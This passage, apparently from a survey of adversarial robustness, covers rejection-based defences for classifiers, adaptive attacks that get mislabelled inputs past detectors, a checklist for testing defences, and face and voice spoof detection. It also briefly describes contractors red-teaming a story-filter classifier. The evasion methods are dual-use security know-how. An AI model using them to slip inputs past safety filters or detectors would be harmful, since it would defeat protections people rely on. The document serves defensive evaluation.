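The team proved that if no η_k moves by more than ρ, the strength changes by a factor of at most e^ρ and each class probability by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a strength of 21 stays between 19.0 and 23.2, and a probability of 0.905 can't fall below 0.74. However, ρ may not be small on a new image, because training reduces the change only on training images and only for the alterations that PGD finds.

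Alignment also differs from CCAT. It trains the classifier to produce the same evidence for an altered image as for the original, so a confident correct label should stay confident and correct. The alignment term itself does not reward greater uncertainty when the label does change.

EV-AT averaged 71.84% accuracy over unaltered and AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.29% for TRADES-AWP, the best existing method on this balance. It also lowered AUGRC from 7.68 to 6.52 and took about a third less time to train. The gain carried over to L2 attacks and to Tiny ImageNet, where EV-AT had higher accuracy and lower AUGRC than IKL-AT. On CIFAR-100 with the simplest variation of the training images, however, IKL-AT had higher accuracy (47.93% against 46.93%) and lower AUGRC (17.52 against 18.02).

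The team then tested the method with parts removed or replaced, using one way of varying the training images. The results are again averages over unaltered and AutoAttack images.

| Version | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full EV-AT | 71.51% | 6.67 |
| Ordinary loss instead of the evidential loss | 69.56% | 7.88 |
| No disturbance of the weights | 68.46% | 8.21 |
| Alignment of α instead of log α | 67.32% | 10.26 |
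| Ordinary PGD attack in training | 71.26% | 6.38 |
| No alignment term | 20.11% | 37.67 |

Removing the alignment term also removes all altered images from training, so accuracy under attack was bound to collapse, and it fell to 0.96%. But accuracy on unaltered images also fell, to 39.25%. Ordinary networks of this kind label over 90% of these correctly, so something else must have gone wrong. Training still disturbed the weights, which may not work without the alignment term, so the drop in average accuracy to 20.11% probably overstates what alignment contributes. The special attack on the evidence matters less than its place in the method suggests, since using an ordinary attack in training instead gave slightly lower accuracy but better AUGRC.

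### Whether AutoAttack looks for confident mistakes

AutoAttack looks for any alteration that produces a wrong label. It counts a wrong label with 40% confidence as a success, the same as one with 99%, but only the second is likely to pass a rejection threshold. The supplement to *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* also gives results for 100 steps of PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. The table compares the two attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks from the earlier comparison.

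| Method | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, PGD | AUROC, AutoAttack | AUROC, PGD | AUGRC, AutoAttack | AUGRC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.63% | 54.42% | 97.49% | 77.69% | 12.32 | 15.92 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.85% | 59.05% | 93.88% | 78.21% | 11.26 | 13.66 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18% | 59.37% | 93.21% | 77.65% | 11.27 | 13.64 |
| EV-AT | 55.38% | 58.67% | 96.98% | 79.06% | 10.70 | 13.62 |

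AutoAttack causes more errors than PGD, but the errors PGD causes are much harder to reject. For plain adversarial training, the AUROC is almost 20 percentage points lower under PGD. This is probably because AutoAttack, like DeepFool, often leaves an image just across the boundary between two classes. If the evaluation also kept the original image whenever AutoAttack failed to change its label, the correctly labelled images would have unusually high confidence, making the errors even easier to separate from them.

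The choice of attack also changes the conclusions. Plain adversarial training ranks errors much better than IKL-AT under AutoAttack, but the two are almost equal under PGD. IKL-AT's extra accuracy therefore no longer appears to come with worse error ranking in this setting. EV-AT's advantage in AUGRC under attack also nearly disappears, with 13.62 against 13.64 for IKL-AT.

A classifier that rejects inputs can face worse attacks than PGD. In its usual form, PGD lowers the probability of the correct class and may spread that probability over several wrong classes, whereas Stutz and colleagues' attack puts it into one. None of the attacks in the EV-AT tests targeted the rejection score.

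Part of EV-AT's lead comes from its rejection score. The team describes this score as the entropy of the class probabilities, but EV-AT's main results probably used a different one, because when the team applied entropy to every method, EV-AT's results got worse while the existing methods' results matched the main tables. With entropy for all, EV-AT's AUGRC under PGD was 13.14 against 13.41 for TRADES-AWP with one way of varying the training images, and 13.16 against 13.28 with another. Its lead was larger on unaltered images, at 2.85 against 3.57 and 3.00 against 3.90. So most of the remaining improvement is in rejecting the network's ordinary mistakes rather than those an attacker causes.

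## Testing against an attacker who knows the rejection rule

A wrong label doesn't help an attacker if the classifier rejects the input. Anyone testing a defence therefore has to search for inputs that the classifier both mislabels and accepts. In many published tests, researchers searched only for wrong labels, or searched poorly for inputs that met both conditions, and later attacks got past most of the detectors involved.

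### Accepted errors as a search problem

Suppose a classifier gives an input x the label f(x) and rejects it if a suspicion score g(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Starting from a genuine input x with the correct label y, the attacker needs an altered version x′ that meets three conditions at once:

size of (x′ − x) ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ y, g(x′) ≤ τ

The second condition always holds for an altered outlier or a fooling input. An attacker who wants a particular label t replaces that condition with f(x′) = t.

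An attack can fail to find x′ even when it exists, so the attack's success rate is only a lower bound on how often the defence can fail. The bound is especially loose for an attack that aims only for the wrong label, because it is not designed to lower g. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* that such an attack may move the input into the region that the classifier rejects.

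A detector may also catch standard attacks only because of the traces they leave, such as the classifier's unusually high confidence on images altered with PGD. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that such a detector can still accept an altered photograph if the classifier's confidence and the photograph's distance from the nearest class boundary are ordinary.

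An adaptive attack avoids these problems. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the limits in the agreed threat model, such as the perturbation budget.

### Ten detectors in 2017

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. One did not know about the detector, one knew everything about it, and one knew how the developer had trained it but had to train a substitute on different data.

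One attack looks for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen label. To account for a detector, the attacker combines it with the classifier into a single function with one extra class, which means "reject". The detector's output, D, is positive when it flags the input. The extra class's logit is the classifier's top logit multiplied by (1 + D). If the top logit is 10 and D is 0.2, the extra logit is 12 and the combined function rejects the input. If D is −0.2, the extra logit is 8 and the function returns the classifier's label. The attacker then runs the same attack on the combined function to search for inputs that are both mislabelled and accepted.

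The table shows results for four of the detectors. The last two columns give the mean L2 size of the change a successful attack needed.

| Detector | Data | Caught, attacker unaware of detector | Change needed, no detector | Change needed, detector attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered inputs | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that sees the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
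| Separate network that sees inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement under dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first row shows the method of Grosse and colleagues. Once the attacker accounted for the extra class, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the images were only 10% larger. Keeping the weights secret hardly helped, since 98% of attacks computed on a substitute model worked. The detector in the third row had caught 99% of simpler attacks, but it caught 81% of these stronger ones and rejected 28% of genuine images.

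Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. One checked for unusual variation in directions where genuine images hardly vary. It worked on MNIST because the border of a genuine digit is almost always completely black, while an attack usually changes a few border pixels. On CIFAR-10, there was no detectable difference between genuine and attacked images. Another detector measured how close an image's features were to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, it rated the altered image as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

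The dropout detector was the hardest to defeat. It runs the network 30 times with Monte Carlo dropout and rejects inputs on which the outputs vary. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the uncertainty score varied too widely for the attack to balance it against the size of the change. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images, so it would have seemed fairly good if they had stopped there. They then fixed several random versions of the network and searched for one alteration that made all of them output the chosen label, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the successful changes were about five times as large as without the detector, but people still could not see them.

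### Adaptive tests that were too weak

By 2020, nearly all new defences had undergone some kind of adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen of these defences from leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the reported figure.

*The Odds are Odd* describes a detector that adds random noise to an input and checks how much the top logit's lead over the others changes. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of altered CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. They had tried an attack that averages over the noise, but the resulting images still had abnormally large leads. Tramèr and colleagues instead took a genuine image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's logits. The detector caught only 17% of these altered inputs, or 10% in a version with ten sources of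 noise. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier mislabelled every image.

Another defence trains a separate detector for each class and rejects an input if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The developers' attack first changed the label and then raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. That can waste effort, because only the predicted class's detector matters. Raising the "ship" score doesn't help if the predicted class is "truck". For each wrong class, Tramèr and colleagues changed the label to that class and then raised its detector's score. They kept the best result. With a threshold that rejected 5% of genuine images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a version that takes its labels from the detectors, it fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than with plain adversarial training.

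An attacker who must fool both the classifier and the detector usually minimises the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. If λ is too large, the attack keeps making an image the detector already accepts look more genuine, while the classifier still labels it correctly. If λ is too small, the attack keeps increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong label while the detector still flags the image. The attacker doesn't know the right value of λ in advance, and it may change during the attack.

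The *selective* attack works on one goal at a time. Each step uses the gradient of the classifier's loss if the image does not yet have the target label, and the gradient of the detector's score otherwise. The *orthogonal* version also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. If the classifier's gradient is (3, 1) and the detector's is (0, 1), the classifier step follows (3, 0), which leaves the detector's score unchanged to a first approximation.

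They tried these attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, using randomly chosen target labels and thresholds that rejected 5% of genuine images. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the target label and the detector accepted the image. The table shows the better of the two attacks in each case.

| What the detector checks | Success rate in the original tests | Success rate, budget 0.01 | Success rate, budget 8/255 |
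|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to weaknesses planted in training | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Activity in the network's dense layers | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Agreement with a second, transformed classifier | At most 9% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | 100% |

Even when the threshold rejected half of all genuine images, between 62% and 98% of attacks at 8/255 succeeded. The result for the last detector is slightly less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with a small neural network in place of the original decision rule. Neither attack was always better. Against the dense-layer detector at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal one only 37.4%. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method to new defences without adapting it.

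### Attacks that fail for their own reasons

An attack can also have a sensible goal and still get stuck. The defence of Sotgiu and colleagues reads several layers of a network, computes a score s_k for each class, and rejects an input if no score exceeds a threshold. Their adaptive attack leaves the rejection class out of the competition:

minimise over x′ within ε: s_y(x′) − max over wrong classes j of s_j(x′)

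This is close to the right goal but can still reward a rejected image. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If an image scores 0.1 for the correct class and 0.4 for a wrong one, the difference is −0.3, and the classifier rejects it. If an image scores 0.6 and 0.7, the difference is only −0.1, but the classifier accepts it with the wrong label. Because the attack minimizes this difference, the rejected image counts as the better result.

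Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-ran the original type of attack on 100 images at 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 75%. They found that the attack stopped while it was still improving and sometimes got trapped in the rejection region. With more steps and an objective that steered away from rejection, robust accuracy fell to 3%.

They propose six checks for attacks that fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. One looks for gradients that are zero or impossible to compute, and another for a loss that varies erratically when the input changes slightly. A third checks whether the attack was still making progress when it stopped. A fourth looks for attacks that found a successful input along the way but returned a later one that failed. They found this flaw in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. Another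 check applies when the attacker computes alterations on a simplified copy of the defence, and looks for alterations that fool the copy but not the real system.

The last check is to run the attack with no perturbation budget, since a working attack should then always succeed. When Pintor and colleagues attacked CCAT with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the classifier appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. But without a budget, the attack still failed on all ten images they checked, so the 90% is weak evidence of CCAT's robustness. Stutz and colleagues' own attack had already caused far more errors at almost the same budget.

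A defence that passes all six checks could still fail against a better attack. Adversarial training has held up under repeated adaptive testing, within its known limits, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good enough detector of altered inputs can be turned into a good classifier that never rejects anything. Many researchers had assumed that detecting an altered input is much easier than labelling it correctly.

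Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε around a genuine input x. This means that it accepts x with the correct label, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every other input within ε of x. An attacker now changes x by at most ε/2 and submits the result, x̂. The new classifier does not know x. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts it, use the label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for any that the detector accepts, and use the label of the one found.
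3. If there is none, guess.

The search always finds an accepted input, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different accepted input, x″, then x″ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, so x″ is within ε of x. Every accepted input within ε of x has the correct label, so the classifier's answer is right whichever one the search finds. For example, a detector that is robust at 8/255 gives a classifier that is robust at 4/255, on the same share of test inputs. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

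Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of one that it labels differently. Chen and colleagues' detector approximates this in practice by rejecting an input if a small PGD attack changes its label. A rejection option therefore roughly doubles the size of the perturbation that a defence can withstand. Results for certified defences fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at ε = 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at ε = 8/255.

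This gives a quick way to check published results. Tramèr estimated the robust accuracy implied by the results for 14 detectors by subtracting three rates from 100%: genuine inputs rejected, altered inputs missed, and ordinary labelling errors. One detector rejected 20% of genuine CIFAR-10 images, missed at most 19% of altered ones at an L2 size of 4, and had a 5% error rate. Its implied robust accuracy was therefore at least 56%, which in turn implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 size of 2, compared with 10% for the best known classifier.

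The reported results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the state of the art, usually by a wide margin, though for three the lead was seven percentage points or less. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most tested only against fixed attacks, so it is more likely that the detectors were much weaker than reported.

Passing this check doesn't show that a detector works. *The Odds are Odd* had an implied robust accuracy of 66%, below the 79% that the best classifier achieved at half the budget, so its results looked plausible. But the 2020 attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

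The proof shows that a robust detector could be converted into a robust classifier. Robust detection may still be possible, since human vision suggests that robust classifiers can exist. The conversion is impractical, however, because searching every input within ε/2 for an accepted one is intractable for a neural network. Unlimited computation might make robust classification easier, in which case a detector that implied such a classifier would be less surprising. Tramèr doubts this, because current evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does.

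The argument also applies only when a genuine original lies close to the suspect input, and a fooling input has no such original. An altered outlier has one, but the detector should reject that original too, so the search has no correct label to find. The proof therefore doesn't show how hard it is to reject either kind of input. It also doesn't cover altered patches as researchers usually measure them, because patch size doesn't satisfy the distance rule that the proof uses.

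### Attacker effort as a measure

Even if a determined attacker will eventually succeed, a developer can still measure how much work the attack takes. Carlini and Wagner measured the size of the change to the input. A developer could also measure computing time, the number of queries or human working time. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured human working time in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*.

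"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" describes a text classifier trained to filter the output of a story generator. Given three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, the classifier had to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character. An accepted error was an injurious sentence that the classifier let through. Attackers could write any text, so there was no perturbation budget.

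The team retrained the classifier on attacks that contractors wrote by hand, automatic paraphrases of those attacks, and attacks that contractors wrote with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
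|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time in both cases. An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement. On about 100,000 new story snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious, the original and retrained classifiers each let through two of the injurious ones.

However, 26 minutes is not much of an obstacle, and the tool cancelled most of the gain. Contractors with the tool needed only six minutes longer to find a failure in the retrained classifier than contractors without it had needed for the original. The result also depends on who is attacking. The failures that contractors found after retraining tended to be milder or more ambiguous, such as a story that only implied an earlier death. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found failures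 with direct injuries, partly because they used different tactics. A measured time therefore applies only to the people and tools in the test, and a better tool can shorten it.

### A detector from November 2026

Recent work tests detectors against adaptive attacks, but the results need careful reading. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the original classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the *verifier*, to check its labels. If the classifier labels an image "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" too low a probability, the system rejects the image. Each class has its own probability threshold, set to reject about 5% of genuine images.

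The verifier trains on images altered to meet three goals: making the classifier give a chosen wrong label, lowering the verifier's probability for the correct label, and producing activity inside the classifier similar to that produced by genuine images of the wrong class. The third goal uses an *activation signature*, a record of typical values for up to 256 of the classifier's internal units. The signatures are used only during training. The verifier learns to give the altered images their original labels.

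Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the classifier and verifier together. They used PGD, APGD (a version of PGD with an adjustable step size), AutoAttack followed by PGD against the detector, and a Carlini–Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 3. The table shows the percentage of successfully mislabelled images that the detector accepted.

| Data | PGD, 8/255 | APGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack and PGD, 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner, L2 |
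|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 95.6 |
| House numbers | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 photographs | 51.3 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 37.6 |

Four simpler detectors, including confidence and energy, accepted between 97% and 100% of attacks when PGD targeted them directly. The verifier's advantage came from training on attacks. Without that training, its acceptance rate in one CIFAR-10 comparison rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures made detection slightly worse. Removing them lowered the acceptance rate under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%, but also made the verifier less accurate on unaltered images.

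Tramèr's check gives no reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 result. Subtracting the rates of false rejections, missed attacks and ordinary errors leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255, far below what the best classifiers achieve at half that perturbation limit. A more pressing concern is that stronger attacks might lower this accuracy further.

Each attack targeted one assigned class. An attacker who only wants some wrong label could try all nine wrong classes and keep any result that the detector accepts, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the similar per-class detectors. The close agreement between the three attacks at 8/255 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they shared the same limit and the same two goals. Selective or orthogonal steps might do better, and an attack with no limit would show whether the search works at all.

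The low acceptance rate on STL-10 in the L2 results may reflect a tighter limit rather than a better detector. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 to every pixel value has an L2 size of about 1.74, so a limit of 3 allows the attacker considerably larger changes. STL-10 photographs are larger, at 96 × 96 pixels, and the same change would have an L2 size of about 5.2 at full resolution.

The tests did not compare the verifier system with plain adversarial training. Sehwag and colleagues could make an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network output a randomly chosen label on only 22.9% of photographs at 8/255, without any rejection. The networks and attacks differ, and the verifier system has the advantage of keeping the original classifier's accuracy of about 93%, but a developer would want to see both defences under the same attack. The tests also included no fooling inputs or altered outliers.

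### A checklist for testing

1. Fix the classifier, rejection rule and threshold before designing the final attack. State what the attacker knows and may change.
2. Search for inputs that are both mislabelled and accepted. Try every wrong class as a target, run several attacks, and keep the most damaging result for each input.
3. Check the attack itself. Add steps and restarts, average over any randomness in the defence, and confirm that success approaches 100% as the budget grows.
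4. Report the share of genuine inputs rejected and the share of spoofed inputs accepted at the same threshold. Carlini and Wagner suggest including a threshold that rejects 1% of genuine inputs.
5. Include kinds of spoof that were absent from training: other limits on the change, fooling inputs built in several ways, and altered outliers from new collections. Use more than one dataset, and not only handwritten digits.
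6. Record the label given to each accepted input. Count correct labels on altered genuine inputs separately from accepted errors, and list which wrong labels occur most often.
7. Compare the result with an adversarially trained classifier, both under the same attack and at half the budget.
8. Record the time, queries and tools that each successful attack needed, and release the code so that others can try to do better.

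## Detecting spoofed faces, voices and text

Most of the image classifiers described so far sort pictures into classes such as cats and trucks, with an added option to reject. Systems that check faces, voices or the origin of a text are trained with "spoofed" as one of their classes, and a spoof they miss is labelled "genuine". These detectors often make few errors on the kinds of spoof in their training data but can make many more on new kinds, much as an extra class trained on one attack can miss another.

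### Chaining a spoof detector with an identity check

Logging in with a face or a voice takes two checks. The identity check compares the new recording with one the account holder supplied earlier. This check often accepts a good copy too, so a spoof detector is needed to check whether the recording comes from a live person. For faces, the usual spoofs are printed photographs, videos replayed on a screen and masks. For voices, they are replayed recordings and synthetic speech, including one person's speech converted to sound like another's.

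*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional chain for voices, in which the spoof detector runs first and passes only the recordings it accepts to the identity check. If the detector wrongly rejects the account holder, the identity check never runs and can't correct the mistake. If the detector wrongly accepts a spoof, the identity check is the only protection left, and the attacker has copied the account holder's voice to pass it. A live stranger should pass the spoof detector, so only the identity check can stop them.

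The biometrics company ID R&D gives a hypothetical example with 10,000 genuine attempts and 1,000 spoofs. The spoof detector refuses 420 of the genuine attempts and accepts 4 of the spoofs. The identity check then refuses 5 more genuine attempts and accepts 3 of the 4 remaining spoofs. The whole system accepts 0.3% of spoofs and refuses 4.25% of genuine attempts. The spoof detector causes nearly all of those refusals.

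A system can also run both checks and combine their scores. Farhadipour and colleagues multiply them:

combined score = σ(s) · p_genuine

Here s measures how alike the two voices are, from −1 to 1, and p_genuine is the detector's probability that the speech is genuine. The function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) is meant to put the similarity on the same scale as the probability, so that the product is high only when both are high. But σ(s) only ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, so the similarity affects the product much less than the detector's probability does. Suppose the account holder has a similarity of 0.8 and a probability of 0.7, which gives a product of 0.48. A live stranger with a similarity of 0.1 and a probability of 1 ranks higher, with 0.52. The formula therefore needs a detector that nearly always gives genuine speech a probability close to 1.

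### Error rates for spoof detectors

ISO/IEC (2023), the international standards bodies behind the testing standard 30107-3, define two error rates for a spoof detector:

- The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of spoofs of one species that the detector accepts as genuine.
- The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector classes as spoofs.

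A species is a set of spoofs made in the same way from the same material, such as fake fingerprints that share a material and method but have different ridge patterns. For a whole system, including the identity check, the standard defines the *impostor attack presentation accept rate*, which is the 0.3% in the example above.

Counting each species separately matters because an attacker can choose the one that works best. ISO/IEC compare two systems tested on ten species. One catches every spoof from nine species and none from the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. The other catches 85% of the spoofs from each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species can fool it every time. The standard therefore also defines an error rate for the most successful species available to an attacker with given skills and resources. If all ten species are available,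 that rate is 100% for the first system and 15% for the second.

Research papers often report averages instead. The *average classification error rate* (ACER) is the mean of APCER and BPCER, and *Joint Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection Via Simulating Spoofing Clues* (2024) gives a formula for APCER that pools all the attacks. Speech researchers often use the *equal error rate* (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts spoofs at the same rate as it refuses genuine inputs. If 100 of 10,000 calls were spoofs, a detector with an EER of 3.6% would accept about 4 spoofs and refuse about 356 genuine calls at that threshold. Developers need labelled examples of the spoofs to find the threshold, and they won't have these for new kinds of spoof.

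ISO/IEC warn that error rates measured on one set of spoofs may not apply to another. They point out that it is easy to define tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint from current materials by varying age, thickness, moisture and mixture. A test can show that a particular spoof works, but a more skilled tester might get a higher success rate with the same recipe.

### ASVspoof 5

The ASVspoof challenges test detectors of spoofed speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth challenge, which used crowdsourced recordings of 1,922 speakers. The training set contained eight kinds of attack. The development set, which entrants used for tuning, contained eight others, and the final test contained 16 more. The main test had 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 spoofed ones.

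The people who built the development and test attacks tuned them against stand-in spoof detectors and identity checks. Seven of the 16 test attacks also used adversarial filters, such as Malafide, which alters speech to get it past a spoof detector, and Malacopula, which makes it match the target's voice better. The test attacks weren't entirely new, however, because seven of the 16 were modified versions of systems from the development set.

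Two baseline detectors that had done well in earlier challenges had equal error rates of 29.12% and 36.04%. The best entry that used only the supplied data reached 8.61%, and the best in the open condition, which allowed outside data and pretrained speech models, reached 2.59%. Most of the leading open entries used models that had learned general features of speech from large collections of recordings. Some of the gain could also come from outside training data that resembled the test attacks.

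The organisers ranked the spoof detectors by a cost that combines both errors:

cost = 1.90 · (share of genuine speech refused) + (share of spoofed speech accepted)

The weights are based on 5% of recordings being spoofs, and they treat accepting a spoof as ten times as bad as refusing a genuine recording. A detector that accepts everything has a weighted error of 1. The best open entry had a weighted error of 0.075 at the threshold that best suited the test data, but 1.0 at the threshold the organisers had calculated in advance from the weights. That threshold was about −0.64, and the entry's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so the detector would have accepted every spoof. The organisers had encouraged teams to put their scores on the right scale but had not required it. Rescaling would fix the most obvious part of the problem, but a developer would have to do it without examples of future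 attacks.

The organisers' identity check had an equal error rate (EER) of about 5% when it only had to distinguish the target from other live speakers, and a much higher one when it also faced spoofs. Adding one of the baseline spoof detectors reduced a combined error measure, which counts refused users, accepted strangers and accepted spoofs, only from 0.687 to 0.681. The best open entry scored 0.076.

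Farhadipour and colleagues later tested their own detector on the same data. Its EER was 0.24% on the development attacks and 3.60% on the test attacks. The training set included neither set of attacks, so these figures don't simply compare seen and unseen attacks. The test set also added filters and audio compression, although the team had trained the detector with the same types of compression. Four of the test attacks appear both with and without a single added filter, which makes the filter's effect easier to see.

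| Attack | Added filter | EER without filter | EER with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZMM-TTS, synthetic speech | Malafide | 0.76% | 3.48% |
| Voice conversion with real background noise | Malacopula | 0.88% | 4.16% |
| Variant of ToucanTTS, synthetic speech | Malacopula | 1.49% | 4.97% |
| DiffVC, voice conversion | Malacopula | 1.61% | 4.16% |

The filters multiplied the error rate by 2.6 to 4.7. Malacopula did so even though it was designed to fool the identity check. The challenge organisers made these recordings before this detector existed, so an attacker who tuned a filter against the detector could probably raise the error rate further.

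The hardest attack for this detector used no filter. It was made with a pretrained version of YourTTS, which can clone a voice it has not been trained on, and the detector's EER on it was 7.74%, even though the development set also contained a YourTTS attack. The easiest attack to detect, with an EER of 0.48%, was made with XTTS, another pretrained voice-cloning system. A test attack's resemblance to a familiar one is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to detect.

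Weaker detectors could be nearly useless against the filters. One entry, described in *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024), had an overall EER of 25.3% and a detection cost between 0.865 and 1.0 on the adversarial attacks it handled worst. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) reviewed 53 teams' entries in a later paper, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, and found that performance fell under adversarial attacks and on audio compressed by neural networks.

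### Physical and digital face spoofs

Researchers have usually trained separate detectors for physical and digital face spoofs. An attacker presents a physical spoof, such as a mask, to the camera. A digital spoof changes or generates the image itself, for example by swapping one face for another or adding an adversarial perturbation. The ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard covers only attacks at the capture device, but researchers also use its error rates to evaluate detection of digital spoofs.

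*Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2024) introduced UniAttackData, a dataset of both physical and digital attacks. For each person, it contains two kinds of physical attack (prints and replays), six kinds of digital editing and six kinds of adversarial attack. Because every person appears with every kind of attack, a detector can't do well just by learning which people's faces tend to be fake.

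In the first test, training and test data contain the same mixture of attacks. ResNet50, a general-purpose image network, had an ACER of 1.35%, and a vision transformer had 5.92%. Three detectors designed for either physical or digital spoofs ranged from 1.13% to 2.01%. The new method had 0.79%. A year later, *Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) reported 0.37%.

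The second test has two parts, one with only new physical attacks and one with only new digital attacks. The three specialised detectors did much worse on this test and fell behind both general-purpose networks on almost every measure. They had apparently learned the traces of particular attacks instead of what distinguishes a live face.

One response is to collect more kinds of spoof. Liu, Yuan and colleagues extended the collection to 2,875 people, 14 kinds of physical attack and 40 of digital attack in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025). It contains 18,250 genuine videos and 679,097 spoofed ones. In a 2025 challenge on combined attacks, the method in *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) was among the best, with an average classification error rate (ACER) of 2.10%.

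### Training on genuine examples alone

If new spoofs differ from old ones, a developer might train a classifier on genuine inputs alone, which is called *one-class* training. *One-class Learning Towards Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection* (2020) argues for drawing a tight boundary around genuine speech so that anything unfamiliar falls outside it.

In speech research, however, methods called "one-class" often train on spoofed speech as well as genuine speech. *SAMO* (2022) describes the 2020 method as gathering genuine speech into a cluster while pushing spoofed speech away from it. *One-Class Knowledge Distillation for Spoofing Speech Detection* (2023) reports better results than other leading systems on two datasets with unfamiliar attacks. But its final detector learns from a "teacher" network trained on both genuine and spoofed speech, so those results don't show that training on genuine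 speech alone is enough.

*SLIP* (Huang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, using face detectors tested on a kind of spoof that was missing from their training. The two-class detectors had trained on other kinds of spoof, and the one-class detectors had trained on no spoofed images. The table averages the share of spoofs accepted and the share of live faces refused, so random guessing gives 50%.

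| Detector | New masks | New prints | New replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| IADG, two-class | 36.50% | 38.56% | 40.04% |
| SAFAS, two-class | 34.48% | 40.09% | 38.45% |
| Four older one-class detectors | 41.07–43.82% | 40.41–48.29% | 37.60–48.78% |
| OC-SCMNet, one-class | 20.85% | 28.99% | 29.61% |
| SLIP, one-class | 17.66% | 25.81% | 27.53% |

The four older one-class detectors mostly did worse than the two-class ones, so one-class training alone wasn't an advantage. The two better one-class detectors both use a substitute for spoofed images. OC-SCMNet generates artificial spoof features. SLIP uses written descriptions, such as one of a fake face with a mask covering its upper part, and a network that already connects words with images. SLIP learns to produce a map that is zero everywhere for a live face and marks the covered area for a described spoof. The suspicion score is the average value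 of the map.

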